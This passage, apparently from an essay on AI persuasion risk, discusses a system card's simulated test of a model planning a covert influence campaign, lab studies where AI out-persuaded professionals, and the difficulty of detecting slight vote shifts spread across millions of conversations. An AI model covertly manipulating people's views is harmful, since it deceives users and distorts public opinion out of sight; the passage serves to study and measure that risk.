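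Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 tests a threat to populations more directly by scoring how well the model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. A version of the model with less safety training scored higher than Claude Opus 5 and slightly lower than Claude Mythos 5.1. But the campaign is simulated, so the score measures what someone could attempt with the model, not how ordinary use changes a real population.

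Neither kind of test can replace measuring the population, because persuasion in a laboratory may not work the same way outside it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a British government study of nearly 20,000 conversations in which AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. He argues that there is no sign of such persuasive power in the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, also gives more weight to the apparently modest real-world effects than to the lab results, and rates current systems as more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional persuader.

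Their evidence is a good reason not to multiply a laboratory effect by the number of users, but it is less informative about slight influence spread over millions of ordinary conversations. Investigators can look for a covert campaign's accounts and targets, but a shift of a third of a percentage point in how everyone votes would leave no such traces.
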